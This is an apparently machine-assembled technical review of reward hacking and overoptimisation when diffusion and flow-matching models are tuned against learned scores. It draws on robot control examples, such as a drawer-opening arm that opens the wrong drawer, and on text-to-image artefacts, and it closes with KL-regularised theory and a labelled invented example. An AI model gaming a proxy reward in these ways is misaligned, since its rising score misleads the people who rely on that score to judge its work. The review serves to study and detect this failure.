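# Reward hacking and overoptimisation when diffusion models serve as control policies

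## Diffusion policies and the scores used to improve them

A diffusion model is a neural network that generates data by starting from random noise and removing the noise in steps. The technique became famous through image generators, and from about 2022 researchers also used it to choose actions for robots and simulated agents. A model used this way is called a policy, meaning a program that maps what a robot observes to what it does next. *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* (Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues, 2025) calls diffusion the de facto standard in robotics for policies learned from demonstrations.

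Diffusion policies are usually trained first to imitate recorded demonstrations. When they fail too often, developers train them further to raise a score, which might be a learned reward, a predicted return or a success signal from a simulator. This is the proxy score. The true outcome is what the designer wants, measured independently of that score. Text-to-image models optimised heavily for a learned score tend to score well but produce worse pictures. It is less clear whether robot behaviour also gets worse under heavy optimisation.

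### From noise to an action chunk

*Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu et al., 2023) introduced the standard design for a diffusion policy. The policy takes the last few observations $O$, typically camera images, and generates an action chunk $A$, a short sequence of actions produced together.

Training starts from a clean chunk $A^0$ out of a demonstration and mixes in Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$ at a randomly chosen level $k$:

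$$A^k=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_k}\,A^0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}\;\varepsilon$$

The factor $\bar\alpha_k$ falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as $k$ rises to its maximum $K$, so $A^K$ is close to pure noise. The denoiser $\varepsilon_\theta$ learns to predict the noise $\varepsilon$ from the observation $O$, the noisy chunk $A^k$ and the noise level $k$ by minimising the squared error $\|\varepsilon-\varepsilon_\theta(O,A^k,k)\|^2$.

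Generation runs the other way. The policy draws $A^K$ at random and repeats one step until it reaches $A^0$:

$$A^{k-1}=c_k\left(A^k-\gamma_k\,\varepsilon_\theta(O,A^k,k)+\sigma_k z\right)$$

Each step subtracts part of the predicted noise, adds a little fresh noise $z$ and rescales the result; $c_k$, $\gamma_k$ and $\sigma_k$ follow a fixed schedule. Chi and colleagues point out that this is also a noisy step of gradient descent, with the denoiser supplying the gradient. This makes it natural to add a second gradient, as guidance does. They trained with 100 noise levels but used only 10 steps on the real robot with the DDIM sampler, which took about 0.1 seconds per chunk. DDIM can also run with $\sigma_k=0$, so the starting noise fully determines the chunk.

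The robot executes only some of the actions the policy predicts, for instance 8 out of 16. It then takes a new observation, and the policy generates a new chunk of actions.

Diffusion policies have an advantage over older policies because they can learn several distinct ways of doing a task. In one of Chi and colleagues' tests, a robot pushing a T-shaped block can go round it on the left or the right. A Gaussian policy, which outputs a single bell-shaped distribution around one action, tends to average the two routes. The diffusion policy learns both and commits to one in each attempt. Reward optimisation can later make the policy lose one of these routes, which is called mode collapse.

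Flow-matching policies are closely related to diffusion policies, and most of what follows applies to them too. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (Nahim, Khan and Ju, 2026) explains that the network learns a velocity field that carries a noise sample to an action along a deterministic path, often in fewer steps than diffusion. A deterministic path has no step-by-step probabilities for reinforcement learning to adjust, so some methods add randomness back in.

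A diffusion planner predicts future states as well as actions. *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (Janner, Du and colleagues, 2022) introduced Diffuser, a model trained on whole trajectories of states and actions, laid out as a two-dimensional array with one column per time step. At every denoising step, the program overwrites the first state with the agent's real current state. The agent executes the first action of the finished plan and then plans again from scratch. Chi and colleagues dropped the state predictions to gain speed and accuracy. Predicting states leaves more room for error under optimisation, because a plan can contain future states that its actions would never bring about, and a score computed from the plan will still count those states.

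### Ways of pushing the model towards a higher score

Guidance leaves the trained model alone and interferes with sampling. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, introduced classifier guidance to make images match a label more closely. Janner and colleagues carried it over to control by replacing the classifier with a return predictor $J_\phi$, a separate network that estimates a trajectory's total reward from a noisy version of it. An ordinary denoising step draws the next version of the trajectory $\tau$ from a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. The guided step shifts the mean:

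$$\tau^{k-1}\sim\mathcal N\left(\mu+\omega\,\Sigma\,g,\;\Sigma\right),\qquad g=\nabla_\tau J_\phi(\tau)\big|_{\tau=\mu}$$

The gradient $g$ points where the predicted return rises fastest, and the guidance scale $\omega$ sets how strongly the gradient affects sampling. At $\omega=0$, the planner samples behaviour like its training data. Increasing $\omega$ gives predicted return more weight relative to resemblance to the data. In the image version, a scale of $s$ amounts to raising the classifier's probability to the power $s$, so a large scale concentrates samples where the classifier is most confident.

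Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, noted that one can read this procedure as an adversarial attack, that is, a gradient search for inputs that fool the classifier. Nothing in the argument is special to images; a return predictor has a gradient too. Their alternative does without the second network. The denoiser trains with its condition $c$ dropped at random, so that it learns to predict noise both with and without it, and sampling then exaggerates the difference:

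$$\tilde\varepsilon=(1+w)\,\varepsilon_\theta(\tau^k,c)-w\,\varepsilon_\theta(\tau^k)$$

In control, classifier-free guidance can condition on a goal or a desired return. It has no separate score for samples to exploit, but a large guidance weight $w$ still pushes samples beyond anything the conditional model would produce by itself.

Reward-weighted fine-tuning changes the model. It keeps the ordinary denoising loss and multiplies each example by a weight that depends on its score $r$:

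$$\mathbb E\left[\,w(O,A^0)\;\|\varepsilon-\varepsilon_\theta(O,A^k,k)\|^2\right]$$

In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) weighted samples from image models in two ways. One weight is proportional to $\exp(\beta r)$, where $r$ is the reward and a larger $\beta$ favours the best samples more strongly; the other is 1 above a reward threshold and 0 below it. They warn that the method maximises expected reward only very approximately, because the denoising loss is not an exact likelihood. For control, *FlowRL* (2026), a taxonomy of reinforcement learning with diffusion policies, describes versions whose weights come from a critic, or Q-function, which is a learned function that predicts future return from a state and an action.

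Reweighting a fixed dataset can only shift a policy's emphasis among behaviours the dataset already contains. *Reinforcement Learning for Flow-Matching Policies* (2025) instead alternates between weighted training and sampling from the current policy, collecting a new batch whenever the validation reward levels off. Changes to the policy can compound over repeated rounds, along with any bias in the score.

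The third route is reinforcement learning on the denoising process itself. The probability of a finished sample is intractable for a diffusion model, but each single denoising step is a Gaussian whose probability is easy to compute. Black and colleagues therefore treat every step as a decision. The state is the current noisy sample with its context, the action is the slightly cleaner sample, and the reward is zero until the last step, which receives the full score. The update raises the probability of all the steps that led to a well-scored result:

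$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb E\left[\sum_k \nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(A^{k-1}\mid A^k,O)\;r\right]$$

*Diffusion Policy Policy Optimization* (Ren, Lidard and colleagues, 2024) treats each denoising step as a decision nested within the robot's own sequence of decisions. If a task takes $T$ action chunks and each chunk takes $K$ denoising steps, the learner makes $TK$ decisions, and a chunk gets credit for rewards that arrive later in the episode. Unlike guidance, the method doesn't need the gradient of the score being optimised, so it can use a simulator's yes-or-no success signal.

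Ren and colleagues apply the update with PPO, a common algorithm that clips each change in the policy. The clipping compares the new policy only with the one just before it, so many small updates can still add up to a large change. Other methods penalise the KL divergence (a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another) between the current policy and the reference policy, which is the policy before reward optimisation. Ren and colleagues omitted this penalty because, in their experience, the fine-tuned policy kept its natural behaviour without it.

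Best-of-N selection is a lighter method that leaves the model's weights unchanged. It draws $N$ candidate action chunks and executes the one with the highest score. This works only if the model already produces good candidates often enough. *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this limit with reinforcement learning, which can make good candidates more likely.

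Noise-space steering freezes the denoiser and trains a small second policy to choose the denoiser's starting noise. Wagenmaker and colleagues used it on real robots and in some cases raised the success rate from 20% to 90% in fewer than 50 episodes.

### Where the score comes from

Robot studies optimise quite different things under the name of reward, and the differences bear on how a policy could exploit them.

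| Proxy score | What it rates | Does new experience correct it? |
|---|---|---|
| Critic learned from fixed data | An action or chunk in a given state | No, unless the policy goes on to act and the critic trains on the results |
| Return predictor | A whole trajectory, often still noisy | Usually no |
| Visual reward model | An execution, from camera images and an instruction | Usually no |
| Learned world model | Behaviour inside the model's own predictions | Only if training adds new real trajectories |
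| Hand-written simulator reward | Simulator state, such as task completion | No; it is fixed code |

In offline reinforcement learning (the first row), an agent learns from a fixed dataset with no new interaction. The critic may keep training alongside the policy, so it is not literally frozen, but it uses the same data throughout. If it overrates an off-data sample, meaning an action or trajectory unlike anything in the training data, no new observation corrects the error. An online learner would try the action, get a poor return and lower the estimate.

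New rollouts, though, correct only the critic's errors in predicting reward. If the rewards come from a frozen visual model that scores the wrong behaviour highly, a critic trained on fresh rollouts will learn to predict high rewards for that behaviour, and its predictions will be accurate. Studies that report online training have therefore not necessarily corrected their proxy score.

World models have the longest record of being exploited. Janner and colleagues built Diffuser partly because strong planners exploit learned models of the environment and return plans that resemble adversarial examples. Diffuser generates the whole plan from a model of real trajectories, which should keep the plan plausible. But when a learned return predictor guides the sampling, the search can exploit that predictor. *Local Manifold Approximation and Projection for Manifold-Aware Diffusion Planning* (Lee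 and Choi, 2025) traces infeasible plans to inaccuracies in this guidance.

Unlike the other scores, a simulator reward has no learned error. Ren and colleagues, for example, give a reward of 1 when a manipulation task is complete. This kind of reward is still a proxy when the designer cares about performance on a physical robot, or about something the completion test leaves out.

### Overoptimisation and reward hacking

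Overoptimisation and reward hacking can occur separately. Overoptimisation is a trend over training in which further optimisation raises the proxy score while the true outcome stalls or falls. Reward hacking is an individual piece of behaviour that earns a high proxy score without doing what was wanted, whether or not average success falls.

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, supply an example of each from the same simulated task. A robot arm has to open the middle one of several drawers. The proxy score is the success probability from Robometer, a frozen visual reward model that looks at eight frames of the execution. The true outcome comes from the simulator's record of how far each drawer moved, which Robometer never sees. (Despite the paper's title, Robometer is not a critic in the sense of a Q-function.)

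Fine-tuning a diffusion policy's whole denoiser with PPO led to reward hacking in one set of runs. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%, but wrong-object failures, in which the robot performs the requested action on an object the instruction did not name, rose by 10.9 points from 14.1%. In these failures, the robot pulled open the upper drawer. Training on the simulator's own completion signal instead raised success by 13.9 points and left wrong-object failures roughly unchanged, so the extra failures came from the reward rather than from fine-tuning itself. The true outcome was still improving, so this was not overoptimisation, at least over the 40 iterations tested.

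Task success fell in both training runs when Luo and colleagues used a different optimiser, GRPO, which rewards each sample for beating the average of its group. They froze the denoiser and trained a selector to pick one of 24 fixed noise sequences, a restricted form of noise-space steering. The selector settled on the sequences that Robometer scored highest, and wrong-object failures became dominant.

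### Why image results may not carry over

A robot's action chunk changes what the robot observes next, and therefore its next chunk, whereas an image generator's sample is its final output. A small distortion from an inflated score can therefore take the robot into situations missing from its training data, where both the policy and the score are less reliable. But new observations also give the robot a chance to recover, which an image generator doesn't have. Which effect is stronger has to be tested, and probably varies with the task and the length of the chunk.

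Outcomes are also easier to measure in control than in image generation. The quality of a picture ultimately depends on human judgement, which researchers often estimate with a second learned model. Luo and colleagues counted a drawer run as a success if the drawer moved 54 mm, which can be measured directly. Studies of robots can therefore test for overoptimisation more directly than most image studies can. Researchers still have to measure the right thing, because the success rate alone would not have revealed the problem in the drawer runs with PPO.

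Finally, infeasible motions fail physically. An image scorer may well give a high score to a picture of a distorted hand, but a robot cannot follow a plan that passes through a wall. Ren and colleagues saw a physical failure with a Gaussian policy, not a diffusion policy. After fine-tuning, the Gaussian policy assembled furniture in 88% of simulated attempts but in none of 20 attempts on hardware, where its movements were jittery. A diffusion policy tuned on the same simulated task succeeded in 16 of 20 hardware attempts. Physical failure makes some exploits useless and others easy to spot. It does not protect against wrong-object failures, since opening the upper drawer is as feasible as opening the middle one.

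## What reward tuning did to text-to-image models

Experiments on image generators mostly use a small set of public scorers for the proxy score. The LAION aesthetic predictor rates how attractive a picture is. HPS, PickScore and ImageReward are networks trained on people's choices between images to predict which picture a person would prefer for a given prompt. CLIPScore measures how well a picture matches its text. Two other scores are rule-based. GenEval uses an object detector to check that the requested objects appear in the right number, colour and position, and a text-legibility score (OCR) compares the writing in the picture with the writing in the prompt.

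None of these is the true outcome, so researchers usually train on one scorer and watch the others.

### Judging a model by scorers it did not train on

In *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used a quantitative test called cross-reward evaluation. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.4 on one scorer and plotted a second scorer's rating against the first as training went on. A held-out score that rises with the training score suggests real improvement, and one that flattens or falls suggests overoptimisation. They used ImageReward to check training on the aesthetic score, PickScore to check training on HPSv2, and HPSv2 to check training on PickScore.

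They compared two existing ways of training. One was DDPO, the policy-gradient method of Black and colleagues. The other was AlignProp, which uses direct backpropagation. The scorer is itself a neural network and every denoising step is differentiable, so a program can calculate how each weight $\theta$ of the generator affects the score $r$ of the finished image $x_0$ for prompt $c$:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb E\left[\left(\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial\theta}\right)^{\top}\nabla_{x_0}\,r(x_0,c)\right]$$

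This gradient is much less noisy than a policy gradient, which uses only the scores of finished samples. It also points toward whatever change in the pixels raises the score fastest, whether or not that change is sensible.

DDPO and AlignProp both did worse on the held-out scorers than TDPO-R, Zhang and colleagues' own method, which resets part of its critic during training. The same was true for eight animals not in the training prompts. The problem was also visible in the images at an aesthetic score of about 7, where AlignProp produced one fixed painting style and DDPO produced photographs with similar sunlight and grassy backgrounds, even for the prompts "shark" and "fish".

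*Explore or Converge?* (Yan, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a later comparison, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5 with several methods until each raised the aesthetic score from 5.5 to about 6. ImageReward fell from 0.916 for the original model to 0.897 after DDPO and 0.676 after TDPO, the version of Zhang and colleagues' method without the resets. The order of the two methods reversed on PickScore, which was 21.29 for the original model, 20.99 after DDPO and 21.31 after TDPO. A single held-out scorer is therefore not enough to tell which method overoptimises more.

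### Proxy score up, held-out score down

*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest numbers. It fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a flow-matching model, using GRPO without a KL penalty. One run optimised text legibility and another optimised GenEval.

| Measure | Original model | After 600 steps on text legibility | After 2,000 steps on GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text legibility | 0.58 | **0.93** | 0.60 |
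| GenEval | 0.63 | 0.52 | **0.95** |
| HPSv3 | 9.70 | 8.11 | 6.73 |
| ImageReward | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| PickScore | 22.40 | 21.82 | 21.92 |
| CLIPScore | 28.2 | 27.9 | 28.4 |
| Diversity | 21.84 | 18.15 | 15.6 |

The model tuned for legibility wrote the requested words on its shop signs, but its pictures were noisy and had blurred backgrounds. All four held-out quality scores in the table fell. This fits the definition of overoptimisation, to the extent that those scores reflect the true outcome.

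The measured damage depends heavily on which held-out score is used. *Reward Score Matching* (2026) also trained on GenEval and found little sign of damage. CLIPScore rose, and PickScore dipped modestly late in training. The GenEval run in the table had similar results on those two scores, but its HPSv3 fell by almost a third. CLIPScore and PickScore may be insensitive to this kind of damage.

A rising proxy score sometimes reflects real improvement. He and colleagues also trained a model with unpenalised GRPO to draw between one and nine objects. Its accuracy rose from 28% to 77%, and from 1% to 28% on prompts asking for ten objects, which it had never trained on.

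A large gain in the proxy score does not by itself imply overoptimisation, because other reward scores sometimes rise with it. In *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, Kim and Sim (2026) tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5 on HPSv2 with four direct-backpropagation methods and tested the results on DrawBench, a standard prompt set. With one method, DRaFT-LV, the HPS score rose from 24.02 to 25.59 while PickScore fell slightly, from 21.02 to 20.96. With another, ReFL, HPS rose to 31.08, PickScore rose to 21.57, and ImageReward rose from −0.147 to 0.536.

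### Artefacts that score well

A falling held-out score shows that something went wrong but doesn't identify the problem. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) examines the failures directly. The researchers trained Janus-Pro, an autoregressive image generator and not a diffusion model, on four different rewards: HPS, an object detector, a language model that judges whether the image matches the prompt, and HPS combined with the detector.

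Training on HPS gave oversaturated colours and striking backgrounds, while training on the detector or the language model gave plain scenes with the object in the middle. Under all four rewards, including the combination, the models drew malformed objects and bodies, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and, in one case, a human body merged with a bear's head.

Hong and colleagues tested whether the scorers could detect such defects. They collected 202 pairs of images, each pair with the same prompt, in which human annotators had marked one image as clean and the other as having an artefact. HPS scored the clean image higher in 108 pairs, which is no better than chance. The aesthetic predictor did so in 84, somewhat worse than chance. The detector gave both images the same score in 143 pairs, so in those pairs it did not reward the generator for avoiding the defect. ImageReward was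 the most accurate of the existing scorers, at 68% with ties counted as half.

This pair test is stronger evidence about diffusion models than the training runs are, because it tests the scorers, and diffusion studies use many of the same ones. It also explains how artefacts survive training even when the optimiser isn't selecting for them. If a scorer doesn't penalise a defect, any change that raises the score can also introduce that defect.

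Hong and colleagues used GPT-4o as an outside judge to rate images for consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetics, and the results were mixed. Training on HPS raised the 1-billion-parameter model's combined rating from 0.278 to 0.359, and its realism rating also rose. The 7-billion-parameter model's combined rating fell from 0.469 to 0.451, and its realism rating fell from 0.547 to 0.475. The weaker model may have had enough room for real improvement to outweigh the artefacts. Similarly, the drawer-opening robot trained with PPO succeeded more often even though wrong-object failures also became more common.

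### Loss of diversity

The images became more alike in both of He and colleagues' runs. They measured diversity by converting each image in a group into a feature vector and averaging the distances between all pairs. Diversity fell by 17% in the legibility run and 29% in the GenEval run.

Diversity can fall well before the proxy score gets very high. In Yan and colleagues' comparison, the aesthetic score rose by only about half a point, but LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look, fell from 0.646 to 0.601 with DDPO and to 0.517 with TDPO. With DPOK, a policy-gradient method that includes a KL penalty, LPIPS fell only to 0.643.

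*Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (2025) attributes overoptimisation to two causes: reinforcement learning tends to concentrate on a few high-scoring modes, and direct backpropagation relies on brittle gradients from the reward model. Reinforcement learning can reduce diversity even with a perfectly accurate scorer, because maximising the average score doesn't reward a model for continuing to produce its second-best kind of picture. Loss of diversity is therefore weaker evidence of a faulty score than the artefacts are.

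### Damage that grows with optimisation

In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) optimised a model only for a CLIP score of text-image match and checked it every 100 steps with two preference scorers, HPS and HP. The figures are percentage changes from the original model.

| Training step | CLIP (optimised) | HPS | HP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
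| 200 | +3.40 | −0.08 | −0.05 |
| 300 | +6.56 | −2.58 | −1.00 |
| 400 | +7.27 | −2.78 | −4.38 |

Up to step 200, the CLIP score improved with almost no loss in HP. Between steps 300 and 400, it gained less than one more percentage point, while HP lost more than three. Stopping at step 200 would have avoided nearly all of the HP loss, but the CLIP score alone does not indicate when to stop.

Hong and colleagues saw this happen more abruptly. They planned to train for about 3,000 steps on each reward, but the metrics of the model trained on HPS began to collapse shortly after step 1,200.

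Directly changing the strength of optimisation has the same effect. Zhang et al. ran DDPO with either 2 or 100 updates per round of sampling. Using 100 updates raised the training score faster and made overoptimisation worse. He et al. varied the KL penalty. In two otherwise matched legibility runs, a small penalty lowered the final legibility score from 0.92 to 0.86 but raised HPSv3 from 8.32 to 9.89, slightly above the original model's 9.70.

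He and colleagues also found a less obvious source of excess strength in GRPO. Besides comparing each image's score $r_i$ with the group average, the algorithm divides the difference by the group's standard deviation to get $A_i$, the image's weight in the update:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}$$

When all the images in a group score nearly the same, the standard deviation is tiny, and dividing by it turns meaningless differences into large updates. Without the division, legibility ended at 0.92 instead of 0.93, and HPSv3 at 8.32 instead of 8.11. Removing the division helps a little, but most of the damage remains.

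### How quickly each method does damage

Training steps are a poor unit for comparing methods, because methods can use very different numbers of images per step. Comparing models at the same proxy score is fairer.

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared reward-tuning methods on Stable Diffusion v1.5 in *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function*. Two direct-backpropagation methods, ReFL and DRaFT, reached high aesthetic scores, but prompt alignment and diversity fell sharply during tuning. DDPO never reached comparable aesthetic scores, but its diversity still collapsed quickly.

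In a second experiment, Kang and colleagues limited how many times each method could query the aesthetic scorer. SEIKO, which backpropagates through its own learned copy of the scorer, reached an aesthetic score of 7.80 in one variant, but with an ImageReward of −1.69. PPO reached only 6.63, with an ImageReward of −1.35 that varied widely between the three runs. Both methods had a KL penalty. Kang and colleagues' own method reached 7.87 with an ImageReward of +1.14, so a high aesthetic score is possible without a collapse in ImageReward.

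Direct backpropagation probably starts doing damage sooner because it raises the score faster. But these results don't show that policy gradients do less damage for the same gain. In the second experiment, PPO did roughly as much damage for a smaller gain. Kim and Sim's results for ReFL show that direct backpropagation can also raise the held-out scores, at least with the settings and stopping points they used.

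Sampling-time methods can also exploit a scorer, even though they leave the weights unchanged. Damage can't build up from one image to the next, and the strength of optimisation is measured by the guidance scale or the amount of search per image. *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024), a survey, names potential reward hacking as a drawback of steering samples with an explicit reward. *MIRA* (2025) describes reward hacking as a notable problem for methods that optimise the sampler's noise, even with regularisation. Optimising the sampler's noise closely resembles noise-space steering in robots. *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) lists a method, DAS, that regularises specifically against overoptimisation at sampling time. Kim and Sim also point to earlier work in which easily fooled classifiers made samples worse under classifier guidance, while classifiers hardened against adversarial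 inputs reduced the problem.

None of the fine-tuning comparisons above included sampling-time guidance, so they offer no basis for ranking its speed against the other two routes.

### Second scorers as a stand-in for people

Nearly all of this evidence uses one learned model to check another, and that can mislead in either direction.

Checking a tuned model with other scorers can understate the damage, because the scorers are related. HPSv2 and PickScore are both fine-tuned versions of CLIP, and the aesthetic predictor is a small network on top of CLIP's features. If one of them overrates an image, the others may well overrate it too. The ReFL result therefore calls for some caution, since HPS and PickScore rose together, although ImageReward also rose and it uses a different base model.

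It can also overstate the damage, because scorers legitimately measure different things. *Reward Score Matching* points out that GenEval favours simple, unambiguous images that a detector can recognise, while PickScore also reflects aesthetic taste. Some of the fall in PickScore may therefore come from images that are plainer but do what the prompt asked.

The scorers are also not especially accurate. Ba and colleagues compared them with human choices between pairs of images, where guessing would be right half the time. CLIP matched the human choice on 60% of pairs, HPS on 73% and HP on 88%. An average score can also rise when the scores for most prompts do not. After Ba and colleagues tuned a model on HPS, its mean CLIP score rose, but it beat the original model on CLIP for only 37% of prompts.

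There is less direct human evidence. Kim and Sim used 17 annotators and say their study is too small for firm conclusions. Ba and colleagues found that GPT-4o's judgements of whether reward hacking had occurred matched those of human experts in 90.5% of 200 cases, which suggests that the visible failures are real and fairly easy to recognise. I put more weight on this result and on the annotated artefact pairs than on any small change in a held-out score.

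### The same measurements in control

The image studies give four signatures to look for in robots and simulated agents. Each one has a fairly direct equivalent.

| Signature | Measurement for images | Equivalent measurement in control |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy score up, held-out score flat or down | A second scorer rates the same checkpoints | Proxy score and task success from simulator state, recorded for the same attempts |
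| Artefacts that score well | Scores for matched pairs of clean and defective images | Scores for matched pairs of correct and faulty executions |
| Loss of diversity | Average distance between images for one prompt | Number of distinct routes, or spread of trajectories, from one starting state |
| Damage that grows with optimisation | Held-out score against training steps or KL penalty | True outcome against guidance scale, number of candidates, training steps or KL divergence |

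For a policy that follows a critic, the first measurement compares the return the critic predicts with the return the agent actually gets. If a physical robot has no reliable record of the outcome, a second visual reward model could estimate the return instead, but it would have the same weaknesses as in image generation.

Matched executions should differ in only one respect. For the drawer task, a researcher could record pairs of runs, with the robot opening the middle drawer in one and the upper drawer in the other, and count how often the visual reward model scores the correct run higher. This tests the score before anyone uses compute to optimise it.

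A policy that always pushes a block round the left side has lost a mode, and so some diversity, but it may succeed just as often as before. A useful test of whether the loss matters would include starting states or obstacles that force the policy to go round the right.

Detecting the last signature requires a sweep that continues past the best setting. A paper that reports only its best checkpoint or guidance scale can't reveal even severe overoptimisation just beyond that point.

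## What theory predicts for guidance, reweighting and reinforcement learning

The ideal versions of guidance, reward-weighted fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty all have the same target distribution over behaviour, which a short formula describes. Given some scored attempts by the reference policy, the formula predicts which behaviours optimisation will make more common. It also provides a baseline for identifying where each practical method departs from the ideal.

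### The shared target

Call one complete attempt at a task a rollout, $\tau$, and let $r(\tau)$ be its proxy score. A designer who wants a high score without moving far from the reference policy $\pi_0$ can look for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb E_{\pi}[r(\tau)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb E_\pi\left[\log\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)}\right]$$

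The number $\beta$ is the price of moving away, so a small $\beta$ means strong optimisation. The best policy is

$$\pi_\beta(\tau)=\frac{\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\mathbb E_{\pi_0}\left[e^{r(\tau)/\beta}\right]$$

To see why, we can solve this definition for $\log\pi_0$ and substitute it into the KL term, which turns the objective into $\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the second is at most zero, reaching zero only when $\pi=\pi_\beta$.

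The optimised policy is therefore the reference policy with its rollouts reweighted by the exponential of their score. He and colleagues write this as a ratio between any two samples:

$$\frac{\pi_\beta(\tau_1)}{\pi_\beta(\tau_2)}=\frac{\pi_0(\tau_1)}{\pi_0(\tau_2)}\;\exp\left(\frac{r(\tau_1)-r(\tau_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

A score advantage of 0.12 multiplies the odds by about 3.3 at $\beta=0.1$ and by about 400 at $\beta=0.02$. The first factor also matters, because a rollout that the reference policy produces a thousand times less often than another needs a score advantage of about $6.9\beta$ to become equally likely. This applies whether the rare rollout is an exploit or a better way of doing the task, which is why He and colleagues object to applying the same penalty to every sample.

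Offline reinforcement learning uses the same formula one action at a time. The critic's prediction $Q(s,a)$ for action $a$ in state $s$ takes the place of the score, and the policy that collected the data takes the place of $\pi_0$. Nahim and colleagues describe the result as an idealised target, because it assumes a correct critic. (They and several others write $\beta$ for what is $1/\beta$ here.)

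The formula is slightly idealised for whole rollouts, because a policy controls its actions but not the starting scene or chance events along the way. It cannot raise its average score by choosing easier scenes, so the formula is safest for comparing rollouts that begin from the same scene.

### Which outcomes become more common

Suppose every rollout falls into some outcome class $c$, such as success or wrong-object failure, and let $p_\beta(c)$ be the share of rollouts in that class under $\pi_\beta$. Differentiating the logarithm of that share gives

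$$\frac{d\log p_\beta(c)}{d(1/\beta)}=\mathbb E_{\pi_\beta}[r\mid c]-\mathbb E_{\pi_\beta}[r]$$

Optimisation starts from the reference policy, where $1/\beta=0$. An outcome therefore becomes more frequent under weak optimisation exactly when its mean score exceeds the average over the reference policy's rollouts. For small $1/\beta$, its share changes by roughly

$$p_\beta(c)-p_0(c)\approx\frac1\beta\;p_0(c)\,\bigl(\mathbb E_{\pi_0}[r\mid c]-\mathbb E_{\pi_0}[r]\bigr)$$

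Luo and colleagues apply this rule to robots. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived it for language models, where the outcome of interest was agreement with a user's false belief. They also give the exact change at any strength of optimisation, which is a covariance under the reference policy:

$$p_\beta(c)-p_0(c)=\frac{1}{Z}\;\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\left(\mathbf 1_c,\;e^{r/\beta}\right)$$

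Here $\mathbf 1_c$ is 1 for rollouts in class $c$ and 0 otherwise. When an outcome almost never or almost always happens, this covariance is small under weak optimisation, so the outcome's share barely changes at first.

Because the rule compares an outcome with the average rollout, a scorer can rate every success above every failure and still make one kind of failure more common if most other rollouts score even lower. Checking that a scorer ranks successes above failures therefore does not rule out reward hacking.

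The prediction therefore depends on the policy as well as the scorer. Suppose successes score 0.64, wrong-object failures average 0.61 and other failures score 0.18. If most of a policy's attempts end in other failures, its average score is low and wrong-object failures will become more common. If the policy already succeeds in 90% of attempts, with 8% wrong-object failures and 2% other failures, its average is about 0.63. Wrong-object failures now score below that average, so the same scorer will at first make them rarer.

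Sometimes a policy can exchange only certain rollouts for one another, so Luo and colleagues compare an outcome only with the rollouts it competes with. For example, if a robot's real choice is which of two cubes to stack, the relevant comparison is between stacks of one cube and stacks of the other, excluding attempts that fail to stack anything.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented, although the shares and class averages are close to those Luo and colleagues measured on the drawer task. Successes make up 17% of the reference policy's rollouts and all score 0.64. Wrong-object failures make up 14%, of which 10 percentage points score 0.55 and the other 4 score 0.76, perhaps because the wrong drawer looks especially convincing on camera. The remaining 69% are other failures, which score 0.18.

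Multiplying each group's share by $e^{r/\beta}$ and dividing by the sum of the results gives the optimised policy. The last column is that policy's KL divergence from the reference policy in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

| $\beta$ | Success | Wrong-object failure | Other failure | Mean score | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 17% | 14% | 69% | 0.32 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 29% | 23% | 47% | 0.42 | 0.10 |
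| 0.1 | 49% | 50% | 2% | 0.67 | 1.31 |
| 0.05 | 27% | 73% | 0% | 0.72 | 2.10 |
| 0.02 | 1% | 99% | 0% | 0.76 | 3.15 |

Success and reward hacking rise together at first, because successful and hacked rollouts both score well above the average of 0.32 and replace ordinary failures. Success falls only once ordinary failures are almost gone and the 4% of rollouts that are overrated start to replace successes.

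Every success scores 0.64, so by the derivative formula the share of successes grows until the policy's mean score reaches 0.64. This happens at about $\beta=0.125$, where the success rate is 50%. Overoptimisation begins at this point, although reward hacking is present from the start.

The mean score cannot be used to detect this point, because stronger optimisation never lowers it. Its derivative with respect to $1/\beta$ is the variance of the scores under $\pi_\beta$, which is never negative.

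The first-order rule is roughly accurate early in optimisation. At $\beta=0.5$ it predicts 28% success and 22% wrong-object failures, against exact values of 29% and 23%. It can't predict the results of strong optimisation, because it uses only the average score of each type of outcome. If all wrong-object failures scored 0.61 instead of splitting into 0.55 and 0.76, their average and the first-order prediction would stay the same. But success at $\beta=0.02$ would be 84% instead of 1%, because successes would have the highest score.

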